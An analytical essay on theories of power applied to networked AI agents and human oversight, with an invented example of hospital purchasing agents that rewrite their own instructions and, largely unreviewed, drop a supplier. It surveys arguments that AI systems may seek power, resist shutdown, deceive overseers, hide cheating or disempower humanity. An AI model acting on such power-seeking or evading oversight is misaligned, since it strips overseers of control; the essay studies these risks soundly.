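# Concepts of power in networked and autonomous technical systems, and what they mean for human oversight

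## What power, networked systems and human oversight mean

Political theorists and philosophers of technology use "power" to mean the ability to bring about outcomes, including outcomes for other people. Human oversight is people's ability to know what a technical system is doing, to judge it, and to correct or stop it in time. Oversight is therefore itself a kind of power, and what people need in order to have it depends on where the rest of the power lies. That is easy to find out in a workshop with a foreman, but much harder with software that runs in many copies, on machines with several owners, and alters itself as it runs. Such a system may have no single part in charge, which raises the question of what it would mean for people to be in charge of it.

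Much writing about the control of AI treats power as a hierarchy in which one agent gives orders to another, and the worry is that machines will rise above people. Other accounts place power in the links among many people and things, in rules and roles, or in the roads, payment networks and computers that everybody else needs. People still disagree about whether these accounts replace the hierarchical view or only add to it, though a fair amount of the disagreement is about terminology.

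### Power-to and power-over

Power-to is the ability to bring about an outcome, such as reading a book or swimming across a river. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, or to decide what happens to them. A landlord who is free to evict a tenant has power over that tenant. Power-over can be benign, as when a teacher uses it entirely for the pupils' good. Domination is power-over that is illegitimate or unchecked.

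Theorists disagree about how power-to and power-over are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes one camp that treats power-over as a kind of power-to, the capacity to impose one's will, and another that considers the two concepts fundamentally different and any attempt to combine them a mistake. The disagreement matters less for machines than one might expect, because even if power-over is a kind of power-to, most abilities do not involve power over anyone. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any chemist has gained power-to, but it has not yet reduced anyone's control over decisions.

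Brey (2007), in *The Technological Construction of Social Power*, derives power-over from power-to, using vocabulary that suits technology well. *Outcome power* is the ability to bring about an event or state of affairs, such as a boxer's power to knock down an opponent or a president's power to sign a bill into law. *Control power* is a type of outcome power, the ability to determine what happens to someone or something. Parents have it when they decide whether a child visits friends, eats sweets or watches television. Control can be over a person's behaviour or their situation. A guard who wants somebody out of a building can control their behaviour by threatening them until they walk out, or control their situation by carrying them out.

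*Influence* is weaker because it affects what others do without determining it, as when a friend's praise for a restaurant makes a visit more likely. Brey counts influence as power-to and not as power-over, but he grants that the difference between control and influence is one of degree. Much software works by ranking options, and a ranking that nearly everyone follows without looking further down the page is harder to classify than the friend's praise.

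On Brey's definition, A exercises control over B's behaviour when A acts, or deliberately refrains from acting, with the intention that B do something B would not otherwise have done, and B does it. If a servant cooks a fine dinner to win his landlord's favour, and the landlord never intended this, Brey counts the dinner as an effect of the power relation between them but not as an exercise of power by the landlord. He admits that this is a matter of definition, but the definition has consequences for any system in which unintended effects accumulate.

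### Whether only agents have power

In many older American cities, the housing market favours wealthy and racially privileged people over poor people and members of racially oppressed groups. In *Nobody to Shoot?* (2012), a dialogue between a political scientist and a sociologist, Hayward and Lukes disagree about who has power in this situation.

Steven Lukes attributes power only to specifiable people or bodies who could have made a difference, because part of the point of locating power, for him, is to assign responsibility. In a housing problem, these might be landlords who discriminate or officials who could do something about it and don't. They need not intend the result, or even see it as a problem; failing to act is enough. The combined effect of many renters, buyers, lenders and planners, each going about their own business, also constrains people, but Lukes does not call it power.

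Clarissa Hayward does count these constraints as power, because they are social in origin, people can often change them, and a study of power that leaves them out will miss much of what it set out to criticise. She and Lukes both accept that people can share political responsibility for an outcome to which many contribute and for which nobody is at fault. They disagree about cases in which some people are clearly constrained but no identifiable actor seems responsible. Lukes accepts that power can be exercised through neglect and without intention, so he has fewer such cases to explain away than critics of an agent-centred view might suppose. Software owned by several companies may well create more of these cases.

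Accounts of power also need not choose strictly between agents and structures. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025) describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out without being told. The political theorists Brian Barry and Keith Dowding would object that someone who gains from what others do unprompted is a passive beneficiary, which Dowding considers luck rather than power. Abizadeh replies that the godfather can sit still because he is so powerful, and that every mafioso who still has to plead and bribe envies him. He calls this *elicitory* power, in which an agent gets welcome outcomes without intentionally doing anything to bring them about. On that account, the landlord with the unexpected dinner may have power in the matter even though he has not exercised it.

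The test for elicitory power is whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. The godfather passes because his men would carry out a different wish just as promptly. A farmer who profits from a wet spring fails because his preferences don't affect the rain. This test seems enough to answer the objection that elicitory power is only luck, at least where we can tell what would have happened if the agent had wanted something else.

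Abizadeh also distinguishes the different meanings that writers give to "structural power". Some mean the power of structures themselves, as when lending rules shut a family out of a neighbourhood. Others mean power over structures, such as a legislature's ability to rewrite those rules, or the power a person has because of their position within a structure. Much of the disagreement about agents and structures is between people who have different meanings in mind. In *Agency and structure*, Dowding calls the divide between the two false. Brey holds that agents and structures usually work together, and that one can often tell which of them dominates in a given case. In *Reframing Power*, Busch-Jensen (2026) adds material things and treats power as something that emerges from all three together.

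### Four views, and a complaint about them

One response to the many theories of power is to use several of them. Sattarov's *Power and Technology*, a philosophical study from 2019, sorts the theories into four views and applies each to technology. Waelen's *The Power of Computer Vision*, a thesis on the ethics of AI, adopts the same four views.

The *dispositional* view treats power as power-to, a capacity that somebody may hold for a lifetime without using. Waelen, drawing on the philosopher Peter Morriss, warns that people confuse power with its exercise and with the resources that give rise to it. A company's AI models are such a resource, and whether they give the company power depends on what it can do with them.

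The other three views concern power-over. The *episodic* view, best known in the versions by Robert Dahl and Lukes, focuses on occasions when one party exercises power over another, for example by force or manipulation. *Systemic* power lies in the institutions, norms, laws and group identities that leave some people able to act and others unable. *Constitutive* power, an idea associated with the French philosopher Michel Foucault, shapes what people believe, how they behave and how they see themselves.

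Uzuegbunam (2024), in *Mark Coeckelbergh, The Political Philosophy of AI*, gives a digital example of each of the four views of power. Teaching software that adapts to the student adds to the student's dispositional power. A social media platform that manipulates its users with tailored posts and advertisements exercises episodic power. Control and ownership of data create systemic gaps between individuals, companies and governments. Social media also has constitutive power, because curated content affects how people see themselves and others. The same platform can therefore illustrate two of the views, which is easier to explain if the four are aspects of one thing than if they are rival theories.

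Sattarov thinks the different concepts of power describe different aspects of it. According to Waelen, he bases this argument on the political theorist Mark Haugaard, who treats "power" as a family-resemblance concept. Its uses overlap as the features of relatives do, and its meaning varies with the setting. On this view, power has no single best definition, and a concept of power is useful if it highlights an aspect the others leave out.

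A reviewer of Sattarov's book complained that it makes a great many distinctions, mostly drawn from other people's work, without reaching a philosophical point of its own. That is a reasonable worry about any list of this kind, and calling a concept useful means little unless we say what it is useful for. The boundaries between the four views are also open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by the philosopher Martin Saar that the systemic view is only a more sophisticated version of the agent-centred one, since in both of them power acts on individuals from outside. Hayward proposed systemic power as an alternative to the dispositional and episodic views, and Waelen departs from her by treating it as a complement to them. The distinctions would be useful if they led to different answers about the same case and different advice about what to change in it.

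### AI agents, networked systems and oversight

An *AI agent* is a program, built on an AI model, that pursues a task over many steps and acts through other software. It might read a message, work out what to do next, send a reply and place an order, without anyone having to approve each step. The name can be confusing because philosophers of power often use "agent" for something that acts on intentions, and Abizadeh uses the word only in that sense. Waelen writes that AI exercises power over people, but adds that this is not meant to imply that AI has the sort of agency needed to seek power on purpose. Programmers use the name whether or not the software is an agent in the philosophers' sense.

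Much of this software fits Brey's category of the *technological delegate*, an artefact that someone sets up in advance so that other people will behave as that person wants. A speed bump slows drivers on behalf of road officials, who need not be present. A speed camera also slows drivers, but only because they expect a fine, so its power derives from the officials behind it. Human helpers who are given instructions in advance can play the same role. An AI agent falls between a speed bump and a human helper, because its owner configures it like a device but it then finds its own way of carrying out the task, as an employee would. Brey's definition requires the owner to have intended the effect on other people, so the more an agent works out for itself, the less of its behaviour will meet that condition.

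A *networked system* is one whose behaviour arises from many connected parts, which may have different owners. Examples include an electricity grid and a market in which shops' pricing programs monitor one another's prices. An engineer could inspect every program in that market and still fail to predict their combined behaviour. A *self-modifying system* changes its own instructions, memory, code or trained parameters (the numbers inside a model that training sets), or helps to build its successor. Rewriting a page of instructions is a relatively shallow form of self-modification.

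*Human oversight* involves both power-to and power-over. Knowing what a system is doing is power-to, and Waelen interprets the common demand for transparent AI as a demand for this power, so that people can find out how decisions about them are made. Controlling the system, by stopping or correcting it, is power-over. Someone can easily have one without the other, such as a clerk who has a complete log but no authority to cancel anything, or a director who has an off switch but does not know when to use it. Either the knowledge or the control may also come too late, for example after goods have shipped.

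### A constructed example: the hospital group's purchasing agents

In this invented example, a hospital group buys its supplies through 40 AI agents. It rents all of them from one model company, and they run on one company's cloud. The agents bargain with suppliers' AI agents and rewrite their own working instructions as they go. Together they place 2,000 orders a day, and one manager can review 60 of them.

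Sixty orders is 3 per cent of the daily total of 2,000, and little more than the 50 that each of the 40 agents places on average. The other 1,940 go through every day without anyone looking at them, and the agents' instructions may have changed since the manager last read them.

Suppose a small maker of surgical gloves notices, after some weeks, that the hospitals have stopped buying from it. Nobody at the hospital group decided this. Several agents had each added a line to their instructions saying that the firm was slow to reply, and together those lines caused the orders to stop.

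Several parties could be said to have power over the glove maker. The manager can cancel any order that comes up for review, but orders that the agents never place don't come up. The hospital group's directors could end the rental immediately if they had another way to buy gloves. Nobody at the model company has heard of the glove maker, yet a change to the company's model could alter how all 40 agents behave at once. The cloud company has no say in any purchase but could halt all of them. The agents did drop the glove maker, but it is far from obvious that they wanted anything, and the suppliers' agents they bargained with may have influenced what they learned to prefer.

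It is no easier to say who has power over the hospital group or over the agents. It is also unclear whether the manager, with 60 orders on the screen, has any.

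## Power as domination of one agent by another

The hierarchical account of power starts with one party that can make another comply. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed what he called an intuitive idea of power: A has power over B to the extent that A can make B do things that B otherwise wouldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both as definitions of power-over, and notes that even Dahl's sharpest critics seemed to accept that power is exercised over others.

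The two definitions can differ on whether someone has power. Suppose a head nurse's staff are happy to do whatever she asks. On Weber's definition, she has power if she would probably get her way even over their objections. On Dahl's, she has power if they would have done something else without her. Dahl's "insofar as" also makes power a matter of degree. Both definitions require somebody in the position of A, which helps when there is a wrong to put right, because people know whom to complain to.

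Dahl looked for power in open decisions, where preferences clash and one side wins. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out that people can also win by keeping an issue off the agenda. Steven Lukes added a third dimension, in which the powerful shape what others want so that no conflict arises. He regarded all three views as variants of one conception, in which A exercises power over B by affecting B in a way contrary to B's interests. In *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, Tumin and Edelmann (2025) propose a further, "pre-emptive" face of power, in which AI systems act on forecasts and narrow the options before anybody sees a decision to make.

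All three dimensions appear in the hospital group's purchasing. When a supplier's agent holds out for a higher price and then gives way, the hospital's agent has won a decision. Whatever selects the 60 orders that reach the manager sets the manager's agenda. If the agents also write the summaries on the manager's screen, they may gradually lead the manager to prefer suppliers who reply quickly. A manager could therefore win every open disagreement with the agents and still have little power over what the hospitals buy.

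### Power that nobody uses

Lukes later adopted the dispositional view of power. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a capacity to interfere can be a wrong even if its holder never uses it. Pettit led the revival of republicanism, an old tradition (unrelated to the American party) that defines freedom as having no master. On his definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices open to the other. Sparrow (2023) applies this definition to superintelligent machines in *Friendly AI will still be our master*.

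The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) uses a bicycle to illustrate several forms of interference. A can destroy B's bicycle, slash a tyre so that B must repair it before riding, or convince B that only idiots ride bicycles. Interference is arbitrary if A can choose it without having to take account of B's interests or opinions. A tax interferes with people's choices, but Pettit does not count it as domination if they can effectively contest it.

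The standard example is a slave whose master never gives an order. If freedom is the absence of interference, this slave is free, which few people would accept. *Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025), a thesis on AI and republican freedom, adds the example of a wife in a patriarchal society who needs her husband's permission to see her friends. Even if he says yes for years, she can't rely on any plan she makes.

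Republicans conclude that good behaviour by the powerful does not reduce domination. According to Pettit, domination lasts until something outside the powerful party removes the option of interfering or makes it unthinkable. The only inner restraint he accepts is one that leaves the party unable to interfere, as a deep-seated neurosis might. *Digital Domination* (2025) uses Pettit's term "antipower" for the reciprocal power that free people have over the individuals and institutions that govern their lives.

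A common objection to treating the mere ability to interfere as domination is that it covers too many cases. Strong people can overpower weak ones, persuasive people can talk the gullible out of their savings, and carers could hurt the people they look after, yet most of them never will. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman suggests that only actual or attempted interference should count. Ian Shapiro describes a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child, but everyone knows he only attacks the black children. It seems odd to say that he dominates the white children just as much.

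Defenders can reply that a capacity counts only if its holder could use it without risking a penalty. On this view, a carer whom the law would punish for violence has much less dominating power, or none. Friedman's proposal also awkwardly implies that a woman who avoids her husband's violence by constantly flattering him is no longer dominated. The appeal to penalties seems right for carers but is harder to apply to software. A fine can't deter software itself, so any deterrent has to work through the people who run it.

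Keith Dowding raises a related problem about groups. Some combination of other people could always stop any given person from doing what they want, so everybody would seem to be dominated all the time. Pettit and Christian List answer that a group dominates only if it is organised well enough to act as one agent. A class of students that could drive out its professor does not pass this test, though it might if the students had agreed to do it. The 40 purchasing agents cut off the glove maker without any agreement among themselves, so on this test they did not dominate the firm as a group. The hospital group that rents them could dominate the firm, because it is an organisation with directors and rules.

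### Whether a benevolent superintelligence would be a master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence, an intellect far beyond ours in nearly every field, have tried to work out how to make it friendly. Sparrow argues that success would not make us free, because we would be like a dog that has the run of the house only for as long as its kind owner allows.

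Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power used for our good is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it. This answers the possible objection that a friendly machine's power would not be arbitrary because the machine would interfere only in our interests.

Sparrow thinks power has to be "hostage to reason" in two ways. Its holder must listen and give reasons that people can accept, and people who are not convinced must be able to check that power, in the last resort by overthrowing the holder. He concedes that there is some merit in the idea of a superintelligence that only asks people what they want and then carries it out, like a civil service that never makes policy. Such a machine could listen perfectly well. But the literature on superintelligence assumes that it could also defeat any attempt to limit its power, in which case it would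 fail the second condition.

A guarantee that the machine would never turn against us would push republican intuitions to their limits, as Sparrow admits. He still thinks the machine would have to be unable to harm us, not just never want to, presumably because its design made the desire impossible. He doubts that we could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixed motives would also be dangerous if the machine's idea of our interests drifted away from our own. But a machine with such a limit would resemble Pettit's neurotic, whose inner restraint does count as a limit on power. The argument is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. It leaves open that a friendly superintelligence of this kind might not be our master, but gives reasons to doubt that we could build one.

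Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would give us grounds to hope that God does not exist. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in our choices, and we could not overthrow him. We could also hardly look him in the eye as an equal, which is Pettit's informal test for freedom from domination. Anyone who would still be glad if God existed has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck suggests rejecting the premise that we should want to be free without qualification.

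Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack alien civilisations to protect its luxury. A superintelligence that can't act against human interests would let the attack go ahead, while one that can would prevent it. The second machine dominates us, but Luck considers that future better. Parents also dominate their children, and the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing this power would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with a dominator who interferes only when it is right to do so.

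Luck therefore accepts that the machine would dominate us but denies that this must be bad. Their views overlap somewhat, since Sparrow allows that there may be circumstances in which we should agree to become AI's pets. Luck's argument depends on the dominator being of the right kind, and Luck is not particularly confident that a superintelligence would be. If it were the wrong kind, people would have no way to remove it. That seems a good reason to keep Sparrow's demand for a check, even for someone who finds Luck's alien example convincing.

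Friedman's proposal would be a more direct reply. If an agent dominates people only by interfering with them or trying to, a superintelligence that left people alone would not dominate them. But their freedom would depend on its continuing to leave them alone, which is the situation Pettit's theory was meant to describe.

If Sparrow is right, it is not obvious what anyone could do beyond following his recommendation to reconsider the research. Republicans usually respond to a dominating institution by reforming it, for instance by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this remedy has no target when the domination comes from a gap in ability. Unelected bodies such as central banks avoid dominating people only to the extent that those they serve can understand, contest and override their decisions. With a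 superintelligence, people would have to override something more capable than themselves, which, according to the paper, will probably require new theory.

The hospital group's manager, by contrast, presumably understands gloves well enough to judge any single order but doesn't have time to judge 2,000 of them. More staff or better reports would help with that, though they might not help with a machine whose reasons nobody could follow.

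### What people would lose

Sparrow assumes a machine that already has overwhelming power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) examines what else would have to be true for people to lose power as AI systems gain it. He describes two forms of disempowerment besides domination. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's power to build a good life, with food, shelter and friendships. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

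The three don't always occur together. Well-kept pets are dominated without being much incapacitated. Bales also imagines people who keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. These people live well but have no say in most of what happens.

Bales assumes that AI systems will seek and acquire power because it helps with almost any goal, though he guesses that they won't do so insatiably. The power that helps with almost any goal is power-to, which AI systems could gain without taking any from people, whereas domination has a loser by definition. Bales shows that inferring that people must lose power if AI systems gain it confuses these two meanings. The argument therefore requires an extra step, and he considers two.

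AI systems might seek power over people as a means, either to use human labour or to stop people from switching them off. They would have to be strong enough to control people but weak enough to benefit from their work or be threatened by their resistance. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone, and it may not exist, because any system able to control people might have no use for them. Force would also have to work better than trade. Wars damage even the winner, people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and a system that wants labour could pay for it.

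The second possibility is that an AI system could leave people with too little by gathering land, energy and factories for its own purposes, without giving anybody an order. This does not depend on the Goldilocks zone. How much the system would take depends largely on how large its goals are. A program that has to advise on one share trade in the next minute needs few resources, but one that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more.

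Bales ends with ten claims on which the case for radical disempowerment relies, though not all of them need to be true. Among them are that some systems will have goals of this unlimited kind, that goal-driven systems will outnumber people, and that people will voluntarily hand them substantial power. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, that the arguments for expecting it are speculative, and that the matter is unsettled. AI systems have become much more capable since he wrote, which makes the claims about ability easier to accept but does not show that the systems' goals are unlimited or that they would gain more by force than by trade.

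Bales's conclusion seems right for the case he examines, in which AI systems actively seize power. It is less secure for disempowerment in general. Bales notes, mostly in footnotes, that many systems with small goals might together strip people of resources, as locusts strip a field, or leave humanity with little influence without any of them aiming to. He sets these cases aside because they would need their own paper. He also sets aside the possibility that AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and steer. In such cases no single system has to be extremely powerful, although together they would control a great deal.

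The three forms also have different thresholds. If domination includes unused power, as Pettit holds, the ability to control people is enough, and Bales considers it relatively clear that sufficiently empowered AI systems would have that ability. Incapacitation and disenfranchisement depend much more on what the systems do. The hospital group has already experienced something like disenfranchisement on a small scale, losing its say over one supplier to agents whose only goal was to buy supplies. Its directors can regain that say once they discover the loss, but humanity might not be able to reverse a similar loss on a larger scale.

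### Whether the machine or its makers hold the power

Software now often determines who gets a loan or which posts people see, and it is debatable whether the power belongs to the software or to the people behind it. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses "power" only for something that agents exercise, but he thinks a machine can qualify as an agent without being conscious or morally responsible. On his account, a machine very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent.

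A program that applies fixed rules is a tool, and the people who set it up have the power. A system may itself exercise power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast and on too large a scale for its designers and operators to control. Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems with power over their users.

The hospital's agents meet the first condition if the glove maker depends on the hospitals for much of its income. They arguably meet the second, since they write their own instructions and could have written different ones, although philosophers disagree about what "could have" means even for people. The third is the hardest to judge, because the directors have a form of control over the agents as a whole, in that they can end the rental, but nobody was in a position to stop this particular decision. If effective control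 means control over individual decisions, the agents had power over the glove maker. Under Lazar's third condition, a machine's power depends partly on how good its overseers are, so the same software could be a tool in one company and hold power in another.

Lazar also gives three ways to measure power. *Degree* is how large and robust the effects on a person are, including the risks the person is exposed to. *Scope* is how much of the person's life those effects cover. *Concentration* is how many people the same party has power over. The hospital group's power over the glove maker may be high in degree, because lost orders could ruin the firm, but narrow in scope. The model company has less power over each of its customers' suppliers, but if it rents purchasing agents to many organisations, its power is much more concentrated.

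Small effects can also add up. Lazar imagines an evenly divided electorate in which someone can sway each voter by a fraction of a per cent. This gives them hardly any power over any particular voter, but it could be enough to decide the election.

Maas considers developers and deployers, not machines, to be the dominators. The thesis draws on the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, who argues that power-over arises from dependence. If X lacks the means to reach a goal and Y can supply them, X depends on Y, so Y has power over X. In Maas's main example, a bank uses a learning program to decide who gets a loan. Applicants can't approve their own loans, so they depend on the bank and on the people who designed the program. Maas calls the applicant an "end-user", meaning the person the system makes decisions about, even though the bank operates it.

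This power becomes domination when nobody has to account for it. The loan program may learn to reject applicants from a postcode where most earlier applicants failed to get loans, and its makers may be unable to say why it rejected a particular person. Maas identifies three sources of the problem: developers and deployers make the important decisions, the technology leaves gaps in accountability, and wider social structures make it difficult for the people affected to object. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas extends the argument to apparently innocent systems on which people's basic liberties increasingly depend. It is much harder to opt out of healthcare or public administration than to live without Facebook.

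The domination Maas describes comes in degrees. It is worse if there is only one bank, and if the applicant needs a house rather than just spare cash. It is less severe if the bank makes one named person responsible for whatever the program decides. As a remedy, Maas recommends accountability through law and the design of each system. Maas rejects equal power for everyone because most people have neither the knowledge nor the wish to help develop such programs, and is sceptical of ethical guidelines, which critics have dismissed as marketing.

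Maas's developers are a mixed group of managers, programmers, outside experts and writers of open-source code. Maas grants that the power can't be traced to one individual but argues that it exists when all of them are taken together. Pettit and List, however, would count them as a dominator only if they were organised to act together, and many of them have never been in contact. The argument is stronger for the bank or the model company, because each can make a decision and change it.

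Lazar and Maas also draw different conclusions from the fact that nobody fully controls what a learning system does. Lazar concludes that the system itself has power, while Maas concludes that the developers' power is unaccountable. Both could be right, because a company may be unable to predict a system's decisions but still able to retrain or withdraw the system. Maas's view has a practical advantage, because a court can order a company to act, but it might lead regulators to overestimate how much the company can do about a particular decision.

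### Oversight as a chain of command

In the hierarchical account, people oversee machines by having authority over them. This requires a chain of command with someone in charge of every system, a right to approve a system's actions before they take effect, and a way to stop the system. The hospital group formally has all three, with the manager in charge of the agents and the directors in charge of the manager.

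The right to approve is the weakest part. If each manager reviewed 60 orders a day, the group would need 34 managers to review all 2,000, which would defeat much of the purpose of having the agents. Choosing the 60 more carefully, for example by taking the largest orders, would catch some expensive mistakes, but it would not have helped the glove maker, whose orders had stopped.

A better rule might require the manager's approval before any agent adds a line about a supplier to its instructions. The manager would then at least have seen the complaints about slow replies. But each line might have looked reasonable on its own, and the manager would still have had to notice that together they were cutting off a firm.

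The directors can stop the agents, but doing so would disrupt the hospitals, which need gloves every day. Pettit's worry about a doorkeeper concerns someone who can close a door with little loss to themselves. The directors, by contrast, are unlikely to order a stop that would empty the storerooms over one small supplier. They could make stopping less disruptive by keeping a few staff who can order by telephone, or by arranging to suspend one agent at a time.

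This chain of command leaves out the model company and the cloud company, both of which have power over the hospital group. On Maas's account, the group could reduce its dependence by having a second provider ready. It could also ask for a contract naming someone at the model company who must explain any change to the model.

The glove maker is not in the chain either. Better command over the agents would protect the hospital group's interests but leave the firm as dependent on the group's goodwill as before. On Pettit's view, the firm needs some antipower of its own, such as a right to ask why its orders stopped and to get an answer from somebody who can restore them. This right would also help the hospitals, because the firm noticed the missing orders after some weeks, while the manager might never have noticed.

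## Whether AI systems would seek power, and whether that is dominance

Bales assumes that AI systems will seek power. People expect this for two reasons, which they often conflate. One is that intelligent machines would want to dominate others, as members of many social species do. The other is that power is useful, so a system with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire some. The second reason doesn't require a drive to dominate, so showing that machines lack one does not refute it.

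### Whether machines would want to dominate

In a dominance hierarchy, such as a pecking order among hens, the strongest animals feed first when food is scarce. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces this behaviour to natural selection. Living things die unless they keep taking in food and energy, and those that competed well for them left more descendants. Heylighen thinks the same instinct makes people compete for wealth and status, and explains the many coups and poisonings in history.

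Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no such history. Data centre staff keep the models supplied with electricity, and if the supply failed, the models would just stop. People select AI systems for their usefulness, which Heylighen considers the opposite of selecting for selfishness. He worries more that chatbots are too eager to please, and notes that some have encouraged users' paranoid or suicidal thinking.

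Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems are subject to natural selection. Selection can occur without genes, wherever competing things vary and some spread better than others. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy them. Managers who go for months without finding a mistake will stop checking. Once AI systems design their own successors, many generations could pass in minutes, and people could have little influence over which ones survive. Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish, by which he means they will deceive people, preserve themselves and seek power. He describes the scenario as speculative.

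In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks by comparing AI development to the domestication of animals. They argue that AI companies can select for docility, as breeders do, even in a ruthless market. They agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems go feral and reproduce without human supervision.

Both sides therefore accept that AI systems undergo selection, but they disagree about how far people control it. People's choices can have unintended results. Farmers have produced herbicide-resistant weeds by spraying their fields, and a company that withdraws every agent it catches cheating may be left with agents whose cheating it can't detect. An agent that is useful to its customer may also harm others. If the hospital group keeps whichever purchasing agents get the lowest prices, it will favour agents that are hard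 on small suppliers, and the hospitals may be very pleased with them.

None of this is much like an animal dominance hierarchy, though. High rank gets an animal food and mates, but an AI agent spreads when customers rent it, and outranking other agents doesn't bring it more customers. Competition could make AI systems ruthless without making them care about rank. Heylighen's objection seems right about dominance, but it doesn't rule out Hendrycks's broader worry.

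### Power as a means to other goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the *instrumental convergence thesis* in 2012. It holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes a short version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot with the goal of fetching coffee could try to avoid being switched off just because it recognises that it can't fetch coffee while off, even if it has no fear of death.

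Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, answers the evolutionary objection by basing the argument on what would help with most objectives, not on an inference from human behavior. Following Bostrom, he lists staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. He suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking".

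A simple case comes from OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek between two teams of AI players. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in the game, and the hiders locked away ramps they had no use for so that the seekers couldn't climb in. Carlsmith adds that the researchers weren't trying to discourage this and had probably designed the game to see whether it would happen.

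Carlsmith's argument for existential risk from AI has six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. First, by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them. Second, there are strong incentives to build such systems. Third, it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use. Fourth, some of the systems in use seek power in these ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, this loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent in 2022.

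Instrumental convergence supports the middle of this argument, but Carlsmith applies it more narrowly than the slogan about coffee, to systems that plan strategically towards goals their designers didn't intend. Even these systems can fail without seeking power. For example, if an AI system running an electricity grid supplies one town and neglects another during storms, it does harm but gains nothing for itself. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted attempts to remove it from the grid.

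Most people don't devote their lives to getting power. Carlsmith attributes this to their circumstances, so he doesn't treat it as a counterexample. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because it takes enormous effort and usually fails, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Laws, scruples and rivals of similar ability also hold people back. How much power an agent seeks therefore depends on its situation as well as its goals.

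An agent with modest goals, such as Bales's program that advises on a single share trade, has less reason to seek power. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* likewise makes exceptions for goals that are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future. But an agent told to keep the hospital group's costs as low as possible forever could always benefit from a bigger budget, longer contracts and fewer people checking its work.

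Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence as well as the drive to dominate. An agent devoted to a single goal would have to consider everything that might get in its way, including termites and sunspots. No computer could examine all the possibilities, since even a chess game allows about 30 to the power of 60 sequences of moves. Language models avoid this problem by choosing next steps that are plausible given the human writing they learned from. Heylighen concludes that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose making paperclips out of people.

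This is a good argument against a machine that removes every possible obstacle, but the thesis that AI systems would seek power doesn't depend on such a machine. An agent only has to notice that a larger budget or an extra password would help with its task. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining every sequence of moves, and people save money without listing everything that might go wrong.

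### Measuring power by averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea into mathematics. They start from the dispositional view in Sattarov's book, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their agent moves between a limited number of situations, or *states*, and a goal is a list that gives each state a value. Power is then, roughly, the average of the best results the agent could achieve for many different goals:

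Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over goals R, of [V(R, s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and R(s) is the value of being in that state under goal R. V(R, s) is the highest total value the agent could obtain from s onwards by acting perfectly for goal R. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later value count for less. Value one step ahead is multiplied by γ, value two steps ahead by γ², and so on. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't affect where it already is. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

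Suppose an agent must choose between a left path that leads to one outcome and a right path that leads to a choice of three. The agent stays permanently in whichever outcome it reaches. We don't know its goal, so we draw the value of each of the four outcomes independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

An outcome worth r then contributes γr + γ²r + γ³r + … = γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying this by the fraction in front gives r. The agent's power at the start of each path is therefore the average value of the best outcome on that path. This is 1/2 on the left, the average of a single draw, and 3/4 on the right, the average of the highest of three draws.

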